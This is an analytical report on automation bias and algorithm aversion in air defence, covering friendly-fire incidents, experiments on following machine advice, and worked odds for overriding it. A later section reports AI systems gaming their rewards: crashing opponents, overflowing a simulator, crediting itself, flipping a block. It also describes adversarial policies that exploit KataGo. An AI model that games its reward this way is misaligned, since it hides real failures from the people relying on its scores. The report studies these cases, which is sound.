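According to The Washington Times (2025), the sailors who had just come on watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that investigators found too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's systems. So the sailors knew the rule about missing replies but did not know that the malfunction made it useless that night.

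A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this fact could matter, and where it would not have been enough. Suppose working IFF gets a reply from 19 in 20 friendly jets and never gets one from a missile. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the track is a missile by 20. If the IFF is not working, nothing replies, so a missing reply doesn't change the odds. An operator who knows that jets are on their way home might start with a 10% suspicion that an approaching track is a missile, while one who thinks they have all landed might start at 90%.

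| What the operator believes | Chance of a missile if he thinks IFF works | Chance of a missile if he knows IFF is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly jets are still returning | 69% | 10% |
| All friendly jets have landed | 99% | 90% |

Seck reports that observers on *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed. If so, telling them about the IFF would have moved them only along the bottom row, and they might well have fired anyway. Like the isolated Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, they also needed to know who was in the air.

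Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators judged the cruiser captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but wrote that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him.

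Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, puts less blame on the crew. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy published its report, he says that at least one operator on *Gettysburg* got a valid IFF reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud, and the report got stuck in the computer. Aegis should refuse to fire at a track with a valid encrypted reply, but according to Eyer those replies were getting stuck too.

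He also says that the Navy had delivered the software with these faults and had not told the ship. If so, the *Gettysburg* case resembles Patriot before 2003, when testers knew of misclassifications but crews did not. Eyer relies on unnamed sources, and the only part of his account the Navy has confirmed is that IFF had a software fault across the fleet. He concedes that withholding a list of known faults is usually harmless, since most are trivial and many would mean nothing to an operator. But it would have been easy to explain that the ship may receive a friendly reply and fail to show it.

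Ignorance of the system was one cause of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, and the investigation provides better evidence of it than exists for any other case here. But it was probably not the largest cause. The crew might have held fire if they had known that jets were still coming in, if the IFF had worked, or if the people who recognised the aircraft had insisted on their identification over the radio.

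### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

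A country's air defences include its fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti jet was responsible. The War Zone thought the damage to one of the F-15s fitted an attack from the air, but could not confirm it. Janes, the defence publisher, said the claim that a single F/A-18 shot down all three F-15s was uncorroborated.

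Neither government has published a finding. Nine months later, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences without citing any result of the investigation. If a fighter pilot fired, the case has little to do with operators of automated ground systems. If a ground battery fired, we would need to know its type, its mode and what its crew saw before drawing any lesson.

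Toropin's article was about another such loss, an F-16 that a second US aircraft shot down on 4 December 2026. Two days later, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

### The engagements nobody investigates

These cases are a biased sample, because people mostly investigate accidents. When a crew correctly shoots down a missile, or correctly refuses to fire at a track the computer has mislabelled, there is usually no public inquiry and often no public record.

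This makes it hard to say how much a knowledge gap raises the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 engagements produce 10 accidents, and that inquiries find a knowledge gap in 8 of them. If crews had the same gap in 800 of the 1,000 engagements, the accident rate was 1% with the gap (8 in 800) and 1% without it (2 in 200), so the gap made no difference. If crews had the gap in only 200 engagements, the rate was 4% with it (8 in 200) and 0.25% without it (2 in 800), a sixteenfold difference. The inquiries would have the same findings in both cases, so someone would also have to find out what crews knew in the 990 engagements without accidents.

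By December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times during the Red Sea campaign, according to Seck, and more than 30 US warships have taken part in the fighting. Public accounts describe *Gettysburg*'s watch team in some detail, but they contain almost nothing about how other crews, many with the same faulty IFF software, told missiles from returning jets. Those crews may have understood the fault and worked around it, or a friendly jet may never have approached them at the wrong moment.

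Correct decisions to override the machine mostly come to light by accident. The *Gettysburg* report mentions a third jet that the crew targeted and spared, but only because investigators were already studying the other two. In 2003 a television reporter revealed that a Patriot battery had studied its data and held fire. But a crew that wrongly holds fire can lose its ship, which leads to an inquiry. The published record therefore contains both kinds of failure and hardly any of the successes.

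Investigators also work with hindsight, and in a complicated system they will nearly always find something that an operator did not know. They may want to protect an institution as well. Eyer complains that the Navy likes to blame such events on one captain, which would lead a report to understate faults in software and planning. A manufacturer or a government might likewise prefer to blame the operator to protect itself.

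In practice, researchers need an experiment to count the uneventful decisions as well as the disasters, because they must record every decision and know the right answer to each.

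## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Researchers study two opposite mistakes in experiments, using cases they write themselves. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, even against contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice more often than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

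### Counting mistakes in both directions

In the usual design, a participant makes a choice alone, sees the machine's advice and may then change his mind. The researchers make some of the advice wrong on purpose, so each disagreement has one of four outcomes, in which the participant accepts or rejects advice that is either right or wrong.

| | Machine is right | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
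| Participant rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

When the participant and the machine already agree, nobody can tell whether he would have followed it.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people protecting drones from hackers, uses two measures based on this design, and a good operator scores high on both. The first is how often participants switched their answer when they were initially wrong and the machine was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the machine was wrong.

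An invented example shows why researchers need both. Three operators each disagree with the machine about 40 tracks, and the machine is right about 30 of them.

| Operator | Switches when machine is right (30 tracks) | Switches when machine is wrong (10 tracks) | Total switches | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches half the time | 15 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Discriminates well | 24 | 2 | 26 | 32 |
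| Always obeys | 30 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

A researcher who counted only switches would conclude that an operator who is good at telling right advice from wrong depends on the machine more than one who switches half the time. Always following the machine also works better in this example than doubting it indiscriminately, because the machine is right three times out of four. So following wrong advice once does not prove bias, since anyone who sensibly follows a reliable machine will sometimes make a mistake by doing so.

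### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and heard after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each of ten test pictures, which hid part of the aircraft. After most answers, an adviser offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

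Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated how the chance of switching after an algorithm's advice varied with a person's background in AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
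| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background followed the algorithm most, people with none were somewhat warier, and people with a great deal changed their answers least. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject.

These percentages include switches to the right answer as well as the wrong one, so they don't measure automation bias directly. Better evidence comes from the participants who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches between a right and a wrong answer were to the right one. Among those with the most, nearly 70% were. That suggests better judgement about when to take the machine's advice, though few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of some 9,000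 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

Many participants also had good reason to take advice, because they did little better than guessing on their own. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answer after an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

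The experiment does not directly test the gap in operators' knowledge. It measured whether people could program or had read about AI, but a Patriot operator needs to know when one particular system makes mistakes. Participants also came to the experiment with different backgrounds rather than being assigned them, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways that affected their answers.

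### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked for mistakes in following advice only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

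When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. These estimates adjust for age, sex, background in AI and practice scores. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to them.

Kahn and colleagues think the academy's teaching about AI and decision-making may explain the result, but they say their study cannot prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career and passed a demanding selection. They took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar, and they were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. Within the combined sample, background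 in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier curve, although the sample was much smaller and the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship.

The study also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45% of trials in both groups, but the counts give reason to doubt this. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included an algorithm's advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with advice. The published total is 516, which suggests that it includes all such trials, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the algorithm. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of them, and the study classes 229 of those as aversion. That would mean cadets started with the wrong answer and refused to correct it about nine times out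 of ten, which is unlikely given that they could identify three aircraft in four. Probably most of the 229 were trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the study provides useful evidence about automation bias but little about aversion.

The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did, yet followed its wrong advice less, so their opinions would not have predicted their behaviour very well. This is a reason for caution about surveys of attitudes. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, for example, varied nine attributes of military AI to see what made US service members willing to work with it, but that willingness does not show what they would do when the machine contradicted them.

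### The Israeli targeting experiments

The largest experiments with military personnel found aversion to machine advice. *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. For these, the researchers rebuilt the screens and functions of a decision support system that a military had used for targeting. Such software recommends targets to a person, who makes the formal decision.

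The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes an experiment on whether people defer more to AI than to human analysts. Participants assessed intelligence about a target that came from one or the other. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, such as harm to civilians. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

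More detailed information removed the gap between human and machine. Explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's recommendations, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). According to a reader's comment on his post, the second experiment added three points of source data to each strike scenario. If only the second experiment had these data, the effect of explanations was estimated by comparing two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than assigning explanations at random within one.

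Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of either effect. With 2,015 participants, even a small difference could be statistically reliable, so the "strong evidence" of aversion does not show how large the aversion was.

The study also defines aversion differently from the aircraft test. It compares how people respond to advice from a human and from a machine, whereas the aircraft test measures how often people reject correct advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of participants approve a strike when a human analyst proposes it and 50% approve the same strike when the software does. By this definition they are averse to the algorithm. But if the software has mistaken a family home for a command post, half of them have still approved a strike on the home. People who trust a machine less than a human do not necessarily trust it too little, and they may still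 miss its errors.

Their reluctance may have been reasonable, because an officer can ask a human analyst how he knows something but cannot question a bare recommendation from software. Extra detail closed the gap, which suggests that participants objected more to the lack of reasons than to the machine. This does not show that the detail made their decisions more accurate.

Reports from Gaza seem to suggest the opposite. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected combatants, and the paper mentions reports that operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that commanders had chosen what level of confidence to accept. An officer can also distrust a machine but approve its targets quickly because his commanders expect him to. Shereshevsky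 calls his work a single study with clear limitations.

The result may not carry over to air defence, because refusing has different consequences there. An officer who refuses a strike on a building keeps the civilians nearby safe, and he can usually ask for more information or strike later. But if a Patriot crew refuses to fire at what the computer classifies as a missile, the missile may kill them within a minute. The same fear of a terrible mistake could therefore lead the officer to reject the machine's advice and the crew to follow it.

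### Advice that people can check, and advice they cannot

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested what happens when people can see the target for themselves. Eighty-one officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy acted as gunners with a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, approached friendly soldiers. The cadet could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

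The labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to ignore the software. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one. The result is weak evidence about Patriot crews, because they cannot see the aircraft to check the label.

French aircrew had the opposite problem. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 40 military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit. During a 15-minute low flight over terrain, each participant received ten proposals from simulated drones. Each proposal was a picture with a statement about where the target lay relative to a landmark. Half the statements were false, and the participant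 had up to 10 seconds to decide whether each one was correct.

On the first flight, the two groups of aircrew answered wrongly 48% and 51% of the time, about the same as chance. The display showed all the information they needed, but they could not work out the answer in time while flying the aircraft. In an operation, their approval would have added nothing to the drone's own assessment.

After the flight, 18 of them practised on a computer for 45 minutes, judging 160 statements and learning after each whether they had been right. The other 22 left without practising. Everyone flew again a day later.

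| Group | Errors, first flight | Errors, second flight | Average response, first flight | Average response, second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

The improvement is large for so little training, but the trained aircrew had practised exactly the judgement that the test required and still got one answer in four wrong. Both groups felt that the work had become easier by about the same amount, so asking crews how they were coping would not have shown a commander which of them could check the machine. Hurault and colleagues report total errors and do not separate false statements that aircrew accepted from true ones that they rejected. The study therefore shows that people could not check the advice, but not whether they tended towards automation bias or aversion.

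Two other experiments come closer to naval and missile work. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) used a simplified ship's radar display. Participants had to manoeuvre their ship and watch how six others responded to work out which one was hostile. An automated aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was usually right. People often followed it, and became faster and more accurate. Half of them were also told why the aid had picked that ship, but this did not improve their performance. This result is compatible with the Israeli finding about explanations, which concerned willingness to approve a strike. An explanation may make people more willing to accept advice without helping them to judge it.

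Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied people matching missiles to missions in a planned strike. The researchers expected planners to rely more on automation when time was short. Under pressure, planners called on the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Asking for a computer's help more often may be the best way to use it when there is too much to do, and is not in itself a bias.

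### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether people could check the advice independently. The Australian cadets could see the stranger's hands, and the software did not sway them. The French aircrew could not interpret the picture in time, and performed at chance. The people in the large aircraft survey were close to guessing even during practice, so they had little to lose by taking advice. An operator who understands his system is better able to check its advice, because he knows which data to check and what they should look like if the machine is wrong.

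Stakes also affect people's choices, but the direction depends on which mistake they fear. In nearly all of these experiments, participants are asked to approve an attack or identify an aircraft, with no penalty for holding back. No experiment makes participants believe they will die if they wrongly reject the machine's warning.

Time pressure is hard to separate from difficulty. In the large aircraft survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had hidden features as well as short time limits, so the increase does not show the effect of time pressure alone. A lack of time can also leave people with no way to check, as happened to the French aircrew.

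Different kinds of experience can affect people's use of machine advice differently. In the aircraft survey, skill at the task made people less likely to switch, while switching first rose and then fell as general familiarity with AI increased. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a computer be right for a year has good reason to trust it, but that trust may leave them less prepared for a failure.

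For air defence, it may matter most whether people form their own judgment before they see the machine's. In the aircraft test, participants gave their own answer first and had to change it to follow the machine when it disagreed. Anyone who was stubborn, tired or indifferent kept his own answer, which could look like algorithm aversion. A Patriot operator sees the computer's label from the start and may never form an opinion of his own. In automatic mode he follows the machine by doing nothing, so the same stubbornness or indifference would produce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft test could not measure errors of omission. Vetoing a launch that is already under way is also a different task from revising an answer on a screen.

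### What a laboratory leaves out

None of these experiments tested an air defence crew at its own console. The participants were rested and safe, and most decided alone. The Patriot crews of 2003 had other soldiers to protect and, in the F/A-18 case, reports from other units to weigh. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, which could show whether a junior operator will dispute a machine's advice when his commander believes it.

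Participants also know that researchers are studying their decisions, and may take more care than they would on an ordinary night. A few minutes of testing cannot reproduce months on watch. The French aircrew had no chance to become bored because they received a proposal every 90 seconds. Half of those proposals were false. The advice in the aircraft test was also wrong about half the time, though participants were not told this and got no feedback that would have shown it.

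Researchers make the machine fail so often because a realistic error rate would give them too few errors to study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a realistic system mislabels 1 track in 1,000, and that 40 operators each judge 200 tracks. The researchers would expect only 8 mislabelled tracks in the whole experiment (40 × 200 ÷ 1,000), too few to estimate a rate of automation bias, and about 82% of the operators would never see one (0.999^200). Raising the error rate to 1 in 10 would give 800 errors, but after seeing the first few, the operators would no longer trust the machine as a crew trusts one that has worked all year.

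## Recommendations that look wrong to the operator

A researcher running an experiment knows which advice is wrong, but an operator at a console knows only that the machine has recommended something he would not have done. A brilliant recommendation can look the same on the screen as a faulty one. He can't treat every such recommendation as an error, because a machine whose advice always matched his own judgement would add only speed.

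A counterintuitive recommendation is one that conflicts with what a trained operator would judge right in the same situation. The operator's sense that the advice is wrong only restates that conflict, so it isn't evidence against the advice. Operators need some further fact to work out whether the recommendation or their own judgment is wrong.

### Label, action and timing

The computer's label may surprise the operator, for example when it classifies an object as a missile and he thinks it is a returning jet. The question of what the object is has a correct answer at that moment, and the track's speed, height and history are all relevant to it.

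The recommended action may surprise the operator even if he accepts the computer's label for the target. Suppose two missiles are approaching and the computer recommends firing at the more distant one. This is sensible if the nearer one will land in empty desert, but disastrous if the computer has mispredicted where it will land. The operator cannot be certain from the screen which plan is better, because that depends on what happens next.

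The timing may surprise the operator even if he agrees about the target and the weapon. The computer may advise waiting ten seconds because a later interception is more likely to succeed, or because its prediction of the target's path is out of date. He can use the wait to check the advice. But if the computer advises firing within five seconds, a ten-second check misses the deadline and has the same effect as refusing.

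Each kind of surprise needs a different check. In the 2003 F/A-18 case, the launch may have surprised the tactical director, but the original mistake was in the track. Asking why the battery had fired so soon would not have uncovered that mistake.

### The odds in a disagreement

The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses invented accuracy figures. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a track is a missile, and assumes that the operator and the machine make errors independently.

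Let *h* be the probability that the operator is right and *m* the probability that the machine is right. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The machine is right and the operator wrong with probability *m*(1 − *h*), and the reverse happens with probability *h*(1 − *m*). When they disagree, the machine is therefore right with probability *m*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)].

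| Operator's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% |

With the most accurate machine, 1,000 decisions divide as follows.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 891 | 9 |
| Operator wrong | 99 | 1 |

The operator and the machine disagree 108 times. The machine is right in 99 of those cases and the operator in 9. An operator who is right nine times in ten overall is therefore wrong in eleven of every twelve disagreements with this machine.

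If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the machine does more good than harm only when the evidence is more than 11 times as likely to appear when the machine is wrong as when it is right (99 ÷ 9). A vague hunch is seldom that strong. Suppose the operator has a hunch in 6 of the 9 cases where the machine is wrong and in 33 of the 99 where it is right. The hunch is twice as likely when the machine is wrong, but acting on it corrects 6 errors and creates 33.

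Knowing how the system fails can provide much better evidence. Suppose the operator has learned that the computer tends to misclassify jets as missiles when the jets are descending towards a friendly airfield. Such a descent occurs in 8 of the 9 cases where the machine is wrong and in 4 of the 99 where it is right, so it is 22 times as likely when the machine is wrong.

| What the operator does when they disagree | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
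|---|---|
| Always trusts himself | 900 |
| Overrides on a hunch | 963 |
| Always follows the machine | 990 |
| Overrides only on the known sign of failure | 994 |

An operator cannot tell from the machine's average accuracy when he should overrule it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof that a rule using only the overall accuracy of person and machine cannot, in general, do better than both. The paper's own analysis finds that the pair can do so only if one party can identify and correct the other's errors. It borrows the term "broken leg" cases from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well when a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning can ignore its prediction for tonight.

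A machine can also help by giving a confidence level with each recommendation instead of a label alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a switch point, the confidence level at which the machine is exactly as likely to be right as the person. Above it, the person should follow the machine. This works only if the machine's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Costs and traffic

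When one mistake would do more harm than the other, the required strength of evidence is 11 times the harm of wrongly overriding the machine, divided by the harm of wrongly following it. If the machine recommends firing at a missile, and failing to fire at a real one would be 5 times as bad as a mistaken launch, the operator needs evidence at least 55 times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right. If the track might be an airliner, and destroying it would be 22 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the figure falls to 0.5. The operator should then hold fire even with no evidence against the machine, and launch only on new evidence at least twice as likely if the machine is right as if it is wrong.

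The starting odds also depend on which answer the machine has given. In the earlier traffic of 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 missiles, a machine that is 99% accurate labels about 10 of the aircraft as missiles, and the operator correctly disagrees on 9 of them. It also recognises nearly all the missiles, and he wrongly disagrees on one of those. So when the machine labels a track a missile and he thinks it is an aircraft, he is right about nine times in ten. When he thinks the track is a missile and the machine labels it an aircraft, the machine is almost always right. The 92% figure averages both kinds of dispute and is badly misleading for either.

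This assumes that his 90% accuracy comes from studying the track itself, without already allowing for the traffic. It also leaves out how bad each kind of mistake would be. In this airspace he should still fire if he thinks a missed missile would be more than about nine times as bad as a lost aircraft.

### Shared errors and unusual conditions

Operators and machines often make the same mistakes, because they rely on the same radar. Suppose the operator shares 6 of the machine's 10 errors instead of 1. He then disputes the machine correctly only 4 times and wrongly 94 times, so the machine is right in 96% of disagreements, a higher share than before. But their agreement is less reassuring, because they now agree on a wrong answer in 6 cases out of 1,000 instead of 1, and nothing prompts anyone to look again.

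*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10 datasets from civilian tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People judging alone disagreed with it in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in roughly 62% of those. The published figures imply that people were right about 69% of the time. With these accuracies, the formula predicts that the AI would be right in 60% of disagreements, close to the actual figure. But it also predicts disagreement in 40% of cases, rather than a third, which suggests that some cases misled both people and the AI.

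When the AI was wrong and one person had correctly disagreed with it, a second person who judged the case independently supported the first only 47% of the time.

Errors can also cluster in unusual situations, such as when neighbouring radars interfere with each other. A machine that makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions might make 1 in 980 ordinary cases and 9 in the other 20.

| Conditions | Machine's accuracy | Operator's accuracy | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
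|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| Unusual, operator unaffected | 55% | 90% | 12% |
| Unusual, operator also confused | 55% | 60% | 45% |

When a recommendation looks wrong to the operator, he should almost always accept it in ordinary conditions and usually keep to his own judgement in unusual ones, unless the unusual conditions have confused him too. The machine's overall accuracy is 99% throughout. He can apply this rule only if he recognises which conditions he is in.

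An enemy may create the unusual conditions deliberately. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won by steering KataGo into positions where KataGo lost a ring of its own stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 56% of its games against an updated KataGo that searched deeply before each move. Human players find these positions easy. A spectator who thought KataGo was blundering would have been right, even though KataGo would beat him in almost any normal game.

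### Strange choices that worked

Aegis executes rules that programmers wrote in advance, as Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* points out, and so does Patriot's identification scoring. If their output looks odd, the likely cause is a fault, or data or a setting that the operator has overlooked. Systems that learn by trial and error can also arrive at tactics that nobody gave them.

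The standard example is move 37. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, and won the match 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game went against all conventional teaching, according to Google Arts & Culture, and experts at first took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and gives the same figure for Lee's 78th move in game four, which helped him win. The figure measures only how unusual a move is, so a terrible move could have the same figure.

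A much older case is a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a space fleet within a fixed budget. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered using his program Eurisko, which had fought about 10,000 simulated battles. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), most players brought about 20 agile ships with big guns, while Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured. In the first battle it lost 50 ships and its opponent lost 19 out of 20, and Eurisko went on to win the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week beforehand, but Eurisko won again.

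Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit. Each morning he read the results of the night's run, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He had weeks for this, and a bad design wasted only computer time.

Advice that looks strange can also work outside games. Breaking Defense reports that Amazon's software directs warehouse workers to put goods on whatever shelf is free, so ketchup may sit beside laptops. This method saves time and money, and Amazon can see that it does because it can measure how long each order takes.

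### Strange choices that exploited a flaw

Another machine won games with an even odder move. In 1997 students at the University of Texas wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report that one program often won by placing a mark absurdly far away. When the other programs expanded their representation of the board to include it, they ran out of memory and crashed. Someone who saw only the moves and the results might have mistaken the distant mark for deep strategy.

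Lehman and colleagues tell a similar story about aircraft landing on a carrier. An engineer named Feldt used simulated evolution to design software that would brake the aircraft smoothly with a cable. He expected slow progress but got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The software was applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or pilot. In reality the force would have been ruinous. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good too soon, a kind of warning sign that experienced users can learn to recognise.

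Eurisko produced a flaw of this sort as well as a winning fleet. It scored each idea's worth, and one of its rules kept rising in value without doing anything useful, by looking for the most valuable ideas and entering its own name as their creator.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain what such cases have in common with move 37. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down. Both the arm and AlphaGo found an unexpected way to score well. AlphaGo's score measured what its designers wanted, which was winning at Go, while the height of the block's bottom face was only a rough stand-in for stacking. Krakovna and colleagues place the two cases on a spectrum and write that they have no objective way to distinguish between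 them.

An air defence system could fail in this way even if testing showed no problems. Suppose developers train it in a simulator where every friendly aircraft answers identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. The system would learn to treat any aircraft that did not answer as an enemy, and would get a perfect score by firing at it early. Officers might mistake this for admirable boldness until the system targeted a friendly jet returning with a broken transponder.

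### A tactic that was partly both

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 produced a tactic that belongs somewhere in the middle. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams build AI pilots for simulated F-16s. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger 5–0. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

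Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. According to the Center for Public Integrity, pilots in training may not face off like this or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents and also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

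The program had a real advantage in its highly accurate shooting, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by DeMay, White and colleagues, who ran the event. But the paper also lists "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features. The program always knew exactly where both aircraft were, which never happens in a real theatre of war (Aviation Today, 2020).

The scoring rules may have helped too. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes them in its account of the program that came second. An aircraft took damage whenever it was 500 to 3,000 feet away inside a narrow cone ahead of its opponent's nose, without any simulated bullets being fired. The fight ended when either aircraft had no health left, so the winner never had to fly through debris. Parts of the second-placed program also learned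 to attack head-on, because their reward gave them no bonus for getting behind the enemy.

When Pope and colleagues moved that program to a different type of graphics chip, rounding differences of about a millionth, far smaller than the errors of real sensors, sometimes turned a win into a loss. Training it on less precise numbers fixed this.

In the simulator, the head-on attack would have beaten a pilot who dismissed it as reckless, but copying it in a real jet might have caused a fatal crash. Separating the insight from the flaw requires testing the tactic under conditions that the simulator left out. DARPA's follow-on programme took a step in that direction by putting AI pilots in a real aircraft, the X-62A, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes.

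### From games to war

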